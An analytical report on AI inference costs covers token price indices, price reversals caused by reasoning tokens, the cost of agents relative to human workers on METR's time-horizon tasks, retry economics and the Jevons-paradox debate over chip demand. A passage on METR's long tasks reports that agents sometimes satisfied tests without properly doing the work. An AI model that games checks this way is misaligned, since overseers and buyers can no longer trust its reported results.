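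Zhu looked for this problem in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Seven of them are older than nearly every model in the data, so Zhu could not compare models released before each benchmark, which could not have trained on it, with models released afterwards. Zhu instead checked whether models from different years did better or worse on a benchmark than their general capability would predict. Six of the nine benchmarks that allowed this test showed such differences.

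Removing those six hardly changed the order of the models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998). But it slowed the fall in the quality-adjusted price by 0.49 log points a year, which would reduce the decline from 52% to about 21%.

The price index changed so much because it depends on how far apart the models are in capability, as well as on their order. Suppose one unit of capability is worth 0.6 log points of price, and a new model sells for the same price as the one it replaces. If the new model is one unit better, the price at constant capability has fallen by 0.6 log points, or 45%. If it is only half a unit better, it still ranks first, but the price has fallen by 0.3 log points, or 26%. The six benchmarks accounted for much of the measured gap between older and newer generations, so dropping them narrowed that gap.

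The shift is about two thirds as large as the measured decline. The audit shows how strongly the result depends on the six benchmarks, but Zhu does not claim that they leaked into training data, since models from different years also differ in other ways. Leaked questions may also have affected Roodman's and MIT's estimates, although GPQA Diamond and the AIME problems are newer than most of the benchmarks Zhu could not check.

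### Did the price per task stop falling?

Zhu also reports that the price of a completed task stopped falling. This finding would strongly support the view that reasoning models cancel out the savings from cheaper tokens, but the evidence for the finding is thin.

Zhu calculated a price per task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark task, then adjusting for capability as before. Over the period Zhu compared, the price per token fell by about 40% a year while the price per task rose by about 60%. Zhu concludes that the increase in tokens reasoning models used per task more than offset the fall in token prices.

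But the 95% interval for the price per task ran from a fall of 36% a year to a fourfold rise. Zhu treats the gap between the two trends as the firmer result, yet the interval for that gap excludes zero only in the most careful of three calculations, and barely. The result also depended on how many months of data each estimate used. With seven months the price per task rose, and with 13 it fell faster than the price per token, although the longer window left fewer data points than Zhu's preset rule required.

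It is still uncertain whether the average price of a task, adjusted for capability, has fallen more slowly than the price of a token. This is partly because Artificial Analysis, which supplied the token counts, began publishing them only in mid-2026. It measured each model once, so its data cannot show whether a model later used fewer tokens for the same work.

### When the cheaper model costs more

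Comparing models at a single point in time gives firmer evidence that token prices are misleading. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight leading models on nine sets of tasks, including contest mathematics, visual puzzles, programming and general knowledge. They ranked the models by list price (the price of a million input tokens plus a million output tokens), and again by what each set of tasks cost to run.

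Eight models form 28 pairs, so the nine sets gave 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more. The share ranged from 10.7% for open-ended chat to 32.1% for MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

The most extreme case also came from MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price about 40% below that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but running the exam cost $219.50 with Flash and $7.84 with Haiku, a 28-fold difference. Haiku seems to have answered without a long chain of reasoning, so the comparison is partly between a model that reasoned at length and one that didn't. Chen and colleagues report a smaller reversal between two models that both reasoned at length. Flash cost 6.2 times as much to run on the exam as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, even though Flash's list price was 4.5 times lower.

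Nearly all of this comes from reasoning tokens. On one AIME problem about the odds of winning a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Flash both found the right answer by a similar method and wrote solutions of similar length. But GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Flash used 11,749, which made Flash's answer 2.5 times as expensive. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without charging for reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

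Across all nine sets, Flash used about six times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.2. This more than offset its lower price per token, bringing its total bill to $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. But the models' relative cost varied by set. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, Flash cost $16.50 and GPT-5.2 cost $68.70.

A buyer cannot easily predict the bill for a single question either. When Chen and colleagues sent a model the same question several times, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. These differences largely average out over thousands of questions, so they matter more to someone with one expensive task than to an operator deciding how many chips to install.

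The study measures the cost of attempting a set of tasks, whether or not the answers are right. Counting only correct answers, as Erol and colleagues do, could create some reversals and remove others. The study also compares models available at the same time, so it cannot show whether the price of a task is rising or falling.

### Fewer tokens for an old result, more for a new one

Newer models often need far fewer tokens to match an older result. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score at low effort with 5 million tokens, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's findings. At those token counts, GPT-5.2 would have been cheaper even at eight times o4-mini's price per token.

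The saving depends on the user accepting the old score. Someone who sets the new model to its highest effort may use as many tokens as before, or more, to get a better result. Token use per task can therefore rise across the market even as the number of tokens needed for any given result falls.

*The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best models on its benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Even at the low end of both ranges, with frontier costs tripling in a year and the cost of a fixed score falling fivefold, getting the best score a year from now would cost 15 times as much as matching today's best score then.

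The study also estimates how much of the improvement in scores went along with higher spending, by comparing the overall rise in scores over time with the rise among models that cost the same to run. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast at constant cost. On mathematics and software problems, higher spending accounted for much less of the improvement. The study suggests that reinforcement learning helped more on those tests, since it can improve a model's answers without directly raising the cost of each one.

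Reinforcement learning may still raise the cost of new capabilities. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that this training makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, whether in reasoning, tool calls or writing. It adds that harder tasks often inherently need more steps, and that training does not seem to fit many more steps into the computation behind a single token. If that is right, later models can cut wasted steps from a hard task, but they cannot make it as short as an easy one.

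### Which price answers which question

The estimates differ so widely mainly because each one holds something different constant.

| What stays the same | Estimated change per year | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model, per token | 9% cheaper (Zhu) | What does a buyer pay who never switches? |
| Capability, averaged over all listed prices, per token | 52% cheaper (Zhu) | How have AI prices changed across the market? |
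| A test score, using the cheapest suitable model | 5 to 10 times cheaper (*The Price of Progress*); 13 times cheaper (Roodman) | How soon will a known capability be affordable? |
| A test score, after removing cheaper hardware and lower margins | About 3 times cheaper (*The Price of Progress*) | How much more can a fixed stock of chips do? |
| Being at the frontier | 3 to 18 times dearer (*The Price of Progress*) | What does it cost to use the best model on the hardest tests? |

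None of these is the average price people pay per task, which depends on which tasks they buy. Suppose that in one year everyone buys easy tasks at $1 each, because nobody thinks hard tasks are worth their $50 price. A year later both prices have fallen by 90%, to 10 cents and $5. If 30 of every 100 purchases are now hard tasks, the average price paid per task is $1.57, up 57% from the year before, even though both kinds of task are cheaper.

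Easy tasks have become cheaper, but the average task now costs more because buyers have moved on to harder ones. A company's bill per task can therefore rise even when the same work has become cheaper. The average task also takes more computing, unless chips have become much cheaper to rent, so a government that looked only at the price of easy tasks would be wrong to expect the need for chips to fall by 90%. Which tasks buyers move on to depends partly on what the same work would cost if a person did it.

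## Do AI agents get dearer relative to people as tasks get longer?

An eight-hour job costs about eight times as much in human wages as a one-hour job. An agent's bill also grows with the length of the job. If the bill grows eightfold too, the agent costs the same share of the wage for both jobs. If it grows eightyfold, an agent that was much cheaper than a person for the short job may cost more than a person for the long one.

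Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to agents. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and that agents usually finish them several times faster than people.

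*METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Ord's hourly rates

In December 2025, Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this trend leaves out cost. The number of tokens models generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold over seven years, so some of the progress might come from spending more than any ordinary customer would pay.

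Ord asked METR what its evaluations cost, but those figures could not settle the question, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to. Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the horizon each model reaches at different spending limits per task. Dividing the limit by the horizon gives a cost per hour of human work.

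At the start of each model's curve, a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, so the hourly cost falls. It reaches its minimum at what Ord calls the sweet spot. After that, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon, until the curve is nearly flat. Ord puts the saturation point where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and acknowledges that the 1% is somewhat arbitrary.

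| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 | $13 where its curve flattens |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | not given | $13 for 45 minutes, $120 for 2 hours |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

GPT-5's two figures correspond to budgets of about $10 and $240, so the budget grows about 25-fold for a task less than three times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

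Ord also listed reasons for doubt. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the costs of o1, an expensive model, so the true figures could be several times lower. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Some models don't give an answer until the budget has nearly run out, which makes them look unproductive at lower budgets. The chart also covers few models, and Ord did not calculate a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date.

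Epoch AI adds that every model in Ord's analysis was state of the art when it was released. The analysis therefore measures what a new capability costs when it first appears and leaves out the later fall in price.

### Longer jobs or worse value

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, distinguishes two reasons an agent might cost more. It may be doing a bigger job, for which a person would also charge more, or it may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second brings agents closer to being uneconomic. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

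Greenblatt also objected to Ord's use of the chart. METR made it by cutting off long runs early and counting unfinished work as failure. An agent that knew it had only $5 to spend would probably work differently and get further. The curves therefore understate what agents can do on a small budget, and Ord accepted this point. But Ord had noticed that a newer model's sweet spot can have a higher hourly cost even when that model is better at every budget.

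A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking directly whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. A longer 2026 analysis on the same blog, written as a reply to Ord, does something similar with METR's records of individual runs. Ord commented on a draft of that analysis.

Ord's critic took each model's successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as that model's horizon. The critic estimated the price of the tokens in each run and divided it by what METR's human experts would have cost. The median ratio was about 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

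The critic then asked how fast horizons would have grown if customers had refused to pay more than a set share of the human cost. For this the critic estimated two probabilities at each task length and multiplied them:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success is within the cap

The affordable horizon is the longest task for which the product is at least 50%. It has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, whether the cap is 1/4 of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or there is no cap. A strict cap rules out some models, but enough cheap ones remain for the horizon to keep doubling at about the same rate. When the critic required 80% reliability instead of 50%, the doubling time was 2.8 to 3.1 months.

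### Why the two calculations disagree

GPT-5's successful runs cost a median of $1.29 on tasks that take a person one to two hours. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range.

The gap arises because a horizon summarises performance on tasks of every length. When the spending limit rises above $10, GPT-5 gains new successes mainly on tasks that take people four to sixteen hours, and few on two-hour tasks. The successes on longer tasks lift the whole fitted curve, moving the 50% point from about 2 hours to about 3.5. Ord's method then divides the budget needed for the longest successes by a horizon much shorter than those tasks. In the critic's example, it divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours.

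The critic also applied a version of Ord's method to newer data and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, depending on the model. These were 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near the horizon, but all were below the $120 an hour that Ord used for an engineer. The newer data therefore don't support the finding that some agents cost more than people, even with a method close to Ord's.

The critic is right here, because a spending limit is a poor estimate of a typical bill. But a buyer can use the limit to judge how much money is at risk, since a failing agent may run until it reaches it. A company that wants every success a model is capable of has to set the limit high and pay for some expensive failures.

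### How far to trust the 3%

The 3% figure counts only successful runs, and agents may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per success doubles to 6% of the human cost. If each failure costs ten times as much as a success, it rises to 33%. When the critic included failed runs, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but stayed about the same for most other models. At the 80% horizon, most attempts succeed, so counting only successes skews the result less, and agents still cost much less than humans.

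Token prices are another weak point. METR's data give only the total tokens for each run, so the critic assumed that half were input and half output and used list prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Agents mostly reread cached text, which is billed at a discount, so if METR's totals include this rereading, the true costs are lower than the estimates. The critic found the estimates reasonably close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks.

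The models also ran in different scaffolds, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its turns. One scaffold may use many more tokens than another for the same job, and no available data held the scaffold constant. The critic argues that differences between scaffolds would have to change costs manyfold to hide a rising trend.

The comparison probably overstates the human cost, which makes agents look relatively cheaper than they are. METR's experts come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, and METR thinks its times overstate what someone familiar with the work would need. If that person took a third of the time, the agent would cost 9% as much as the person instead of 3%. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

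Most of these problems affect the estimated level of agents' cost relative to people more than its trend. An error would have to grow along with horizons to hide a real increase, and counting illegitimate successes might be such an error. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, because the agent had satisfied the test without properly doing the work. If such shortcuts are cheap and more common on long tasks, they make long tasks look cheaper than they are. Long tasks are also scarce. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six between two and four hours in METR's original suite, which METR has since enlarged.

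For software tasks with a clear test of success, the evidence therefore fits a constant ratio of agent cost to human cost better than one that rises with task length. The 3% figure is less certain, but even if it were several times too low, agents would still be far cheaper than people.

### When the budget grows and the model stays the same

In July 2026, METR published new cost data from a single large problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) gave agents the March 2026 record and had them look for improvements.

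To compare agents with people, METR asked two frequent contributors how long their improvements had taken. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain, which it calls the expenditure horizon. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

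The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports verified improvements of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The runs cost around $10,000 each, and METR estimates that people could have achieved a 4% improvement for the same money.

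METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those quickly and cheaply, and running the agent again mostly turns up the same ones. Experiments on the chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a better set-up would have saved money, but METR doubts that it would have raised the best speed achieved.

The human figure rests on two interviews and an AI model's estimates, and METR calls it highly uncertain. The test also leaves out people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them. It doesn't include some models that were out by the time of The Decoder's report, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Still, the result matches the pattern in Ord's curves, where a given model gets more expensive relative to people when its user gives it tasks beyond what it does well. Ord's critic compared different models, each on tasks near its own limit, and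 found no increase. Both findings can be true, as a simple model of failure shows.

### What it costs to retry until something works

Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps, every one of which had to succeed. The chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does. For an agent with a half-life of *h* hours and a task of *t* hours:

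chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

average number of attempts per success = 2^(*t*/*h*)

cost per success = *c* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

Here *c* is the cost of one attempt per hour of task length. With a half-life of one hour, the agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour task takes two attempts on average and costs 2*c*. A four-hour task takes 16 attempts, each four times as long, so it costs 64*c*, or 32 times as much as the one-hour task.

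*Agent Economics* (2026) compares the cost of an agent with a half-life of five hours with that of a person who costs $150 an hour. An eight-hour task costs $597 with the agent and $1,200 with the person. A 16-hour task costs $3,286 with the agent and $2,400 with the person, and a 40-hour task costs about $243,000 and $6,000. Halving the token price halves the agent's bill, but doubling the half-life from one hour to two cuts the attempts needed for a four-hour task from 16 to 4.

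The same formula is consistent with both Ord's view and his critic's. For any one model, the half-life *h* is fixed, so the cost per hour of work rises steeply as tasks get longer. But a task as long as the half-life takes two attempts on average, so it costs 2*c* per hour whether the half-life is one hour or ten. If better models have longer half-lives and *c* stays the same, each new model can do longer tasks at the same hourly cost.

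The failure rate does not seem to be constant, however. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival times, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 this is the half-life model, and with *k* below 1 the risk falls over time. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6. Ord accepts that his own earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. For people, *k* was about 0.37, so they are more likely to succeed at very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon.

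A falling risk makes long tasks much less hopeless. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the formulas give:

| Task length | Success, constant risk | Cost of a success, constant risk | Success, *k* = 0.6 | Cost of a success, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 hours | 25% | 4 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 4 hours | 6% | 32 | 20% | 10 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 1,024 | 9% | 45 |

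Costs still rise faster than task length, but successfully completing an eight-hour task costs 45 times as much as a one-hour task, rather than 1,024 times.

The 2026 figures also fit a falling risk of failure better than a constant one. If the best public models had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, their 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours under a constant risk and 1.8 hours under a falling risk with *k* = 0.6. Metavert reports that METR's estimate was about 1.5 hours, with a range from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. So agents are less dependable on short tasks than the half-life model implies. Nobody knows how short a task must be for 99% reliability, since Hamilton's curve gives a length one twentieth of what METR's gives and the data don't favour either.

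### Why retries need a reliable check

The figures for retries are based on independent attempts, but real attempts are only partly independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt solves 50% of all the tasks, two solve 58% and three solve 63%, and no number of attempts can solve more than 67%. If attempts were independent, one, two and three would solve 50%, 75% and 88%.

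METR normally runs each task six times, so some tasks in the failing third may be very difficult rather than impossible. An agent that solves a task once in 20 attempts would fail all six runs about three quarters of the time. But as Ord noted when he proposed the half-life model, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can by itself make the risk of failure appear to fall with task length. In that case, retrying may help little with the hard tasks.

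The benefit of retries also depends heavily on recognising a success. In experiments that METR (2026) cites, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose roughly 10,000-fold. But without an automatic check, methods such as taking the most common answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

If a person checks the agent's work, the checking can cost more than the agent. Suppose an engineer who earns $120 an hour can review an attempt in a tenth of the time it would take to do the task. For a four-hour task, each review costs $48. At a success rate of 6%, finding one good result takes about 16 reviews, or $768, while the engineer could have done the task for $480. At a success rate of 20%, the reviews cost about $240. Even if the agent is free, retrying saves money only when the agent's success rate is higher than the share of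 the task's time that a review takes.

If a check sometimes approves wrong results, its approvals become less reliable as agents fail more often. Suppose it approves every correct result but also 5% of wrong ones. When half of all attempts succeed, about 5% of the approved results are wrong. When 6% succeed, about 43% are wrong, because there are more failures to let through. The illegitimate successes in METR's long tasks show that agents sometimes produce results that pass a test when they shouldn't.

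Good checks during a task are worth even more than a check at the end. If an agent has a one-hour half-life and starts over after every failure, a four-hour task costs 64*c*. If the task splits cleanly into four one-hour parts, and a test can confirm each part before the next begins, each part costs 2*c* and the whole task costs 8*c*. *Agent Economics* estimates that splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight parts would cut the agent's cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. Many tasks can't be split this cleanly, because a mistake in an early design decision may not show up until the end.

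### What this means for chips

Tokens per task can rise steeply even if the cost per hour of human work stays flat. If tokens cost 3% of a $120 hourly wage, a one-hour task costs $3.60 in tokens and a ten-hour task costs $36. If horizons lengthen tenfold in a year and the price of a token stays the same, the longest tasks agents can do will take ten times as many tokens as the year before. If the price of a token halves because it needs half as much computing, those tasks will take 20 times as many tokens and ten times as much computing.

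In that case a given stock of chips finishes a tenth as many of the longest tasks, but each replaces ten times as much human work, so the chips still replace the same number of hours of human work. An owner of few chips can run tasks as long as anyone else's, but fewer at once. The critic's horizons support this, because capping the budget at 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed progress.

If Ord's original reading were right, chips would matter more. Suppose the computing needed for each hour of human work triples while horizons grow tenfold. The longest tasks would then need 30 times as much computing, and the same chips would replace only a third as many hours of human work on those tasks. Data since Ord's analysis make this less likely as a general trend, but it still fairly describes what happens when someone tries to get more out of an old model by spending more on each task.

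Inference chips are also a poor substitute for a better model on long tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. Larger models gain more from each extra token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller ones gain more on easier tasks.

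Where agents can do the work and a test can confirm it, buyers have room to spend much more on tokens. When an agent costs 3% as much as a person, a buyer could spend 30 times as much on tokens and still spend less than on wages.

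## When does cheaper AI increase the total demand for chips?

A buyer who can afford 30 times as many tokens may not want that many. If AI becomes ten times as efficient and people ask for three times as much work, they need only 30% as many chips as before. If they ask for 30 times as much work, they need three times as many chips.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, traces the argument to 1865, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for a given job. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the idea to AI and presents higher consumption as the normal result of greater efficiency. However, greater efficiency raises consumption only if demand responds strongly enough to price.

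### How strong the response has to be

Suppose that the computing needed for a task falls by a factor *e*, and that sellers pass on the whole saving, so the price also falls by *e*. If the price elasticity of demand is *η*, buyers ask for *e*^*η* times as many tasks. Each task needs 1/*e* as much computing as before, so:

change in total computing = *e*^*η* × 1/*e* = *e*^(*η* − 1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, this gives:

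| Elasticity | Tasks completed | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
| 1 | × 10 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 |

The price per task and the computing per task fall by the same factor, so total spending changes in proportion to total computing. This is why people look for a Jevons effect in spending figures.

The formula applies when prices fall only because tasks need less computing. Prices also fall when sellers cut their margins, sometimes with investors covering their losses. Buyers then ask for more work, while each task takes as much computing as before, so demand for chips rises at any elasticity above zero. If the price falls fivefold and efficiency improves by only 25%, total computing changes by a factor of 5^*η* / 1.25. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, that is a rise of 79%. The extra demand comes from the discount and may disappear with it, so it isn't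 a Jevons effect.

The formula also treats the price of AI as the whole cost of the task. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which is about using AI to evaluate work, warns that cheaper AI may not raise use much where most of the cost comes from integrating it and reviewing its output. In the earlier example of a task with $1 of AI and $20 of human checking, a tenfold fall in the price of AI cuts the total cost by only about 4%. With an elasticity of 1.5, people order 7% more of these tasks, and total computing falls to about 11% of its former level. Demand would respond far more if AI could also do the checking.

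### Cheaper AI or better AI

Elasticity measures how much use of the same AI grows when its price falls. Economists call that growth a movement along the demand curve, and only this kind of growth is a Jevons effect. Use can also grow at an unchanged price because models gain new abilities, companies find new uses for them or managers tell their staff to use them more. Economists call this a shift of the curve.

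Demand created by lower prices is hard to tell apart in practice from demand created by better models. Suppose a company starts paying $20 to have an agent work on its software overnight. If last year's model could have done the job for $500, but nobody thought it was worth that much, the new use is a response to price. If last year's model would have failed at any price, the new use comes from better AI. The distinction matters for forecasts because a Jevons effect requires only further gains in efficiency, while growth from better models requires the models to keep improving.

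Rogelberg reports the most quoted figures, from analysts at the consultancy Bain. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the cost of a token halved and the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would have to satisfy 2^*η* = 5.5, which gives:

*η* = log 5.5 / log 2 ≈ 2.5

(Dividing percentage changes approximates elasticity only when the changes are small, so dividing 450% by 50% to get 9 would be wrong here.) An elasticity of 2.5 would mean a very strong Jevons effect. But if the true elasticity were 1, the price cut would have doubled token use, and other causes would have multiplied it by 2.75. With an elasticity of 0.5, other causes would account for a factor of 3.9.

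Bain attributes the growth in token use to other causes as well as price. Companies upgraded to newer models instead of keeping the old ones and saving money. Agents that could handle harder work used more tokens per query, and teams that trusted AI with such work asked for more of it. The 450% figure is good evidence that token use can grow much faster than token prices fall, but it can't show how much use would have grown if the models had stayed the same.

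Spending figures have the same weakness, and one popular index, from the firm Silicon Data, doesn't measure total spending. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, describes it as a measure of the price and mix of the tokens people use. It can therefore double without anyone using more tokens, if buyers switch to models that cost twice as much. Rogelberg cites the index as showing that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who called this "Jevons paradox in action". The index later declined, which Citadel Securities thinks may partly reflect a move to cheaper models.

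Company revenue is a more direct measure. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to the data firm YipitData. Lower prices can explain little of this growth. *Jevons or DWDM?*, from the newsletter divergentcompute, estimates that effective token prices fell only about 6% during 2026. Even with an elasticity of 2.5, that would raise token use by about 17% and spending by 10%. Anthropic took some of its new customers from rivals, and the price estimate covers the wider market, but a fivefold rise in five months must come mostly from better models and new uses.

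### What the estimates measure

To isolate the effect of price, we need to compare the same product at different prices. This is nearly possible on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often host the same open model and charge different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared daily token use across these hosts in 32,539 observations.

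A comparison that ignored which model each host offered gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is misleading because better models tend to cost more and still attract more use. When Demirer and colleagues compared only hosts of the same model, the estimate rose to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts, is 1.11, with a range of uncertainty from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. The true elasticity could therefore be above or below one.

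Even an elasticity of 1.11 for a single host implies a lower one for the whole market. Suppose a host with a fifth of the market cuts its price by 10% and gains 11% more use, half of it from other hosts. The average market price falls by 2% and total use grows by 1.1%, so the market elasticity is 0.55. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their results as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm rather than from customers.

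The study doesn't rule out a Jevons effect over longer periods. A company that is still deciding whether to use AI won't react to a price change this week, but a large fall over a year may persuade it. Day-to-day price differences can't capture that decision, which may matter more for chips than anything the study measures.

The study also found that buyers spent much of the savings on quality. The lowest price for a model of GPT-4's class fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025 because they kept moving to better models. If better models need more computing per token, this shift supports demand for chips even when lower prices barely increase the number of tokens used.

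OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), compares different models and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This estimate has the same flaw as the first one by Demirer and colleagues. People who pay more for Claude than for a small open model are paying for a different product, so the comparison doesn't show how much more they would use Claude if its price fell.

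A sudden price cut is better evidence. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its new model, by about 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The price of Sol, the most powerful version, did not change. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* tracks use on its marketplace during a discount period from 27 July to 14 August. Daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, so general growth in demand for the GPT-5.6 family explains little of the jump.

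If Luna's price fell by 80%, a 13.8-fold rise in use implies an elasticity of about 1.6. But this figure is for one model with many close substitutes, and much of the increase came from customers of other laboratories. Tokens that move from a rival's model to Luna don't add to the world's total, and they may even need less computing on Luna. In a later post, OpenRouter attributes most of the increase to a combination of new tokens and use taken from competitors. It adds that average daily use was even higher after the discounts ended, mostly because of a few very large users. Those users may reflect a lasting change in demand, but OpenAI's list prices had also fallen in the meantime.

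### Elasticities that come from assumptions

Some of the elasticities in this debate come from theory rather than from observing buyers. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue for what they call a structural Jevons paradox. In their theory, companies that build products on AI respond to lower prices by redesigning their agents as well as serving more customers. The new agents reason for longer, keep more text in memory and call more tools, so each customer's request takes more tokens.

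Zhang and Zhang simulated a market with four AI developers and 50 companies that buy from them, and halved the price of AI partway through. The simulated companies increased reasoning depth by 45%, memory by 38% and tool use by 25%. Token use grew with an elasticity of 1.42.

Zhang and Zhang's simulation calculates what their assumptions imply, although they describe it as empirical confirmation. They imposed the price cut and chose the settings that determine how the companies react, including that an advanced agent uses ten times as much computing as a simple answer. The 1.42 is not based on data about how real customers respond to prices. In their mathematical proof, too, total spending rises only if companies' designs respond strongly enough to price, which is the point in dispute. The mechanism is plausible, and Bain's account of heavier queries fits it.

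*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a study of future energy use, instead sets the elasticity of demand for AI computing between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that computing and electricity are a small part of what AI services are worth. With these values, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut total computing to between 16% and 50% of its former level. With Zhang and Zhang's 1.42, it would raise total computing 2.6-fold. Demand can still grow quickly in the energy study because it also rises with national income, by up to 2.5% for every 1% of economic growth in the most aggressive cases. Rising income would shift the demand curve even without any gain in efficiency.

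A later version of Zhang and Zhang's paper uses real data from OpenRouter up to October 2026. Its main estimate is that a typical model's use rises by only about 0.7% when its price falls by 1%. Other methods in the paper give increases of up to about 2%, and Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that no price experiment identifies the true figure. As with the hosts that Demirer and colleagues studied, these estimates measure how one seller's share responds to price, so the elasticity of the whole market is probably lower.

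None of this establishes that the market's elasticity is above one. The short-run evidence suggests that it is below one when the same AI gets cheaper. Long-run elasticity could be much higher, but nobody has measured it separately from the effect of better models.

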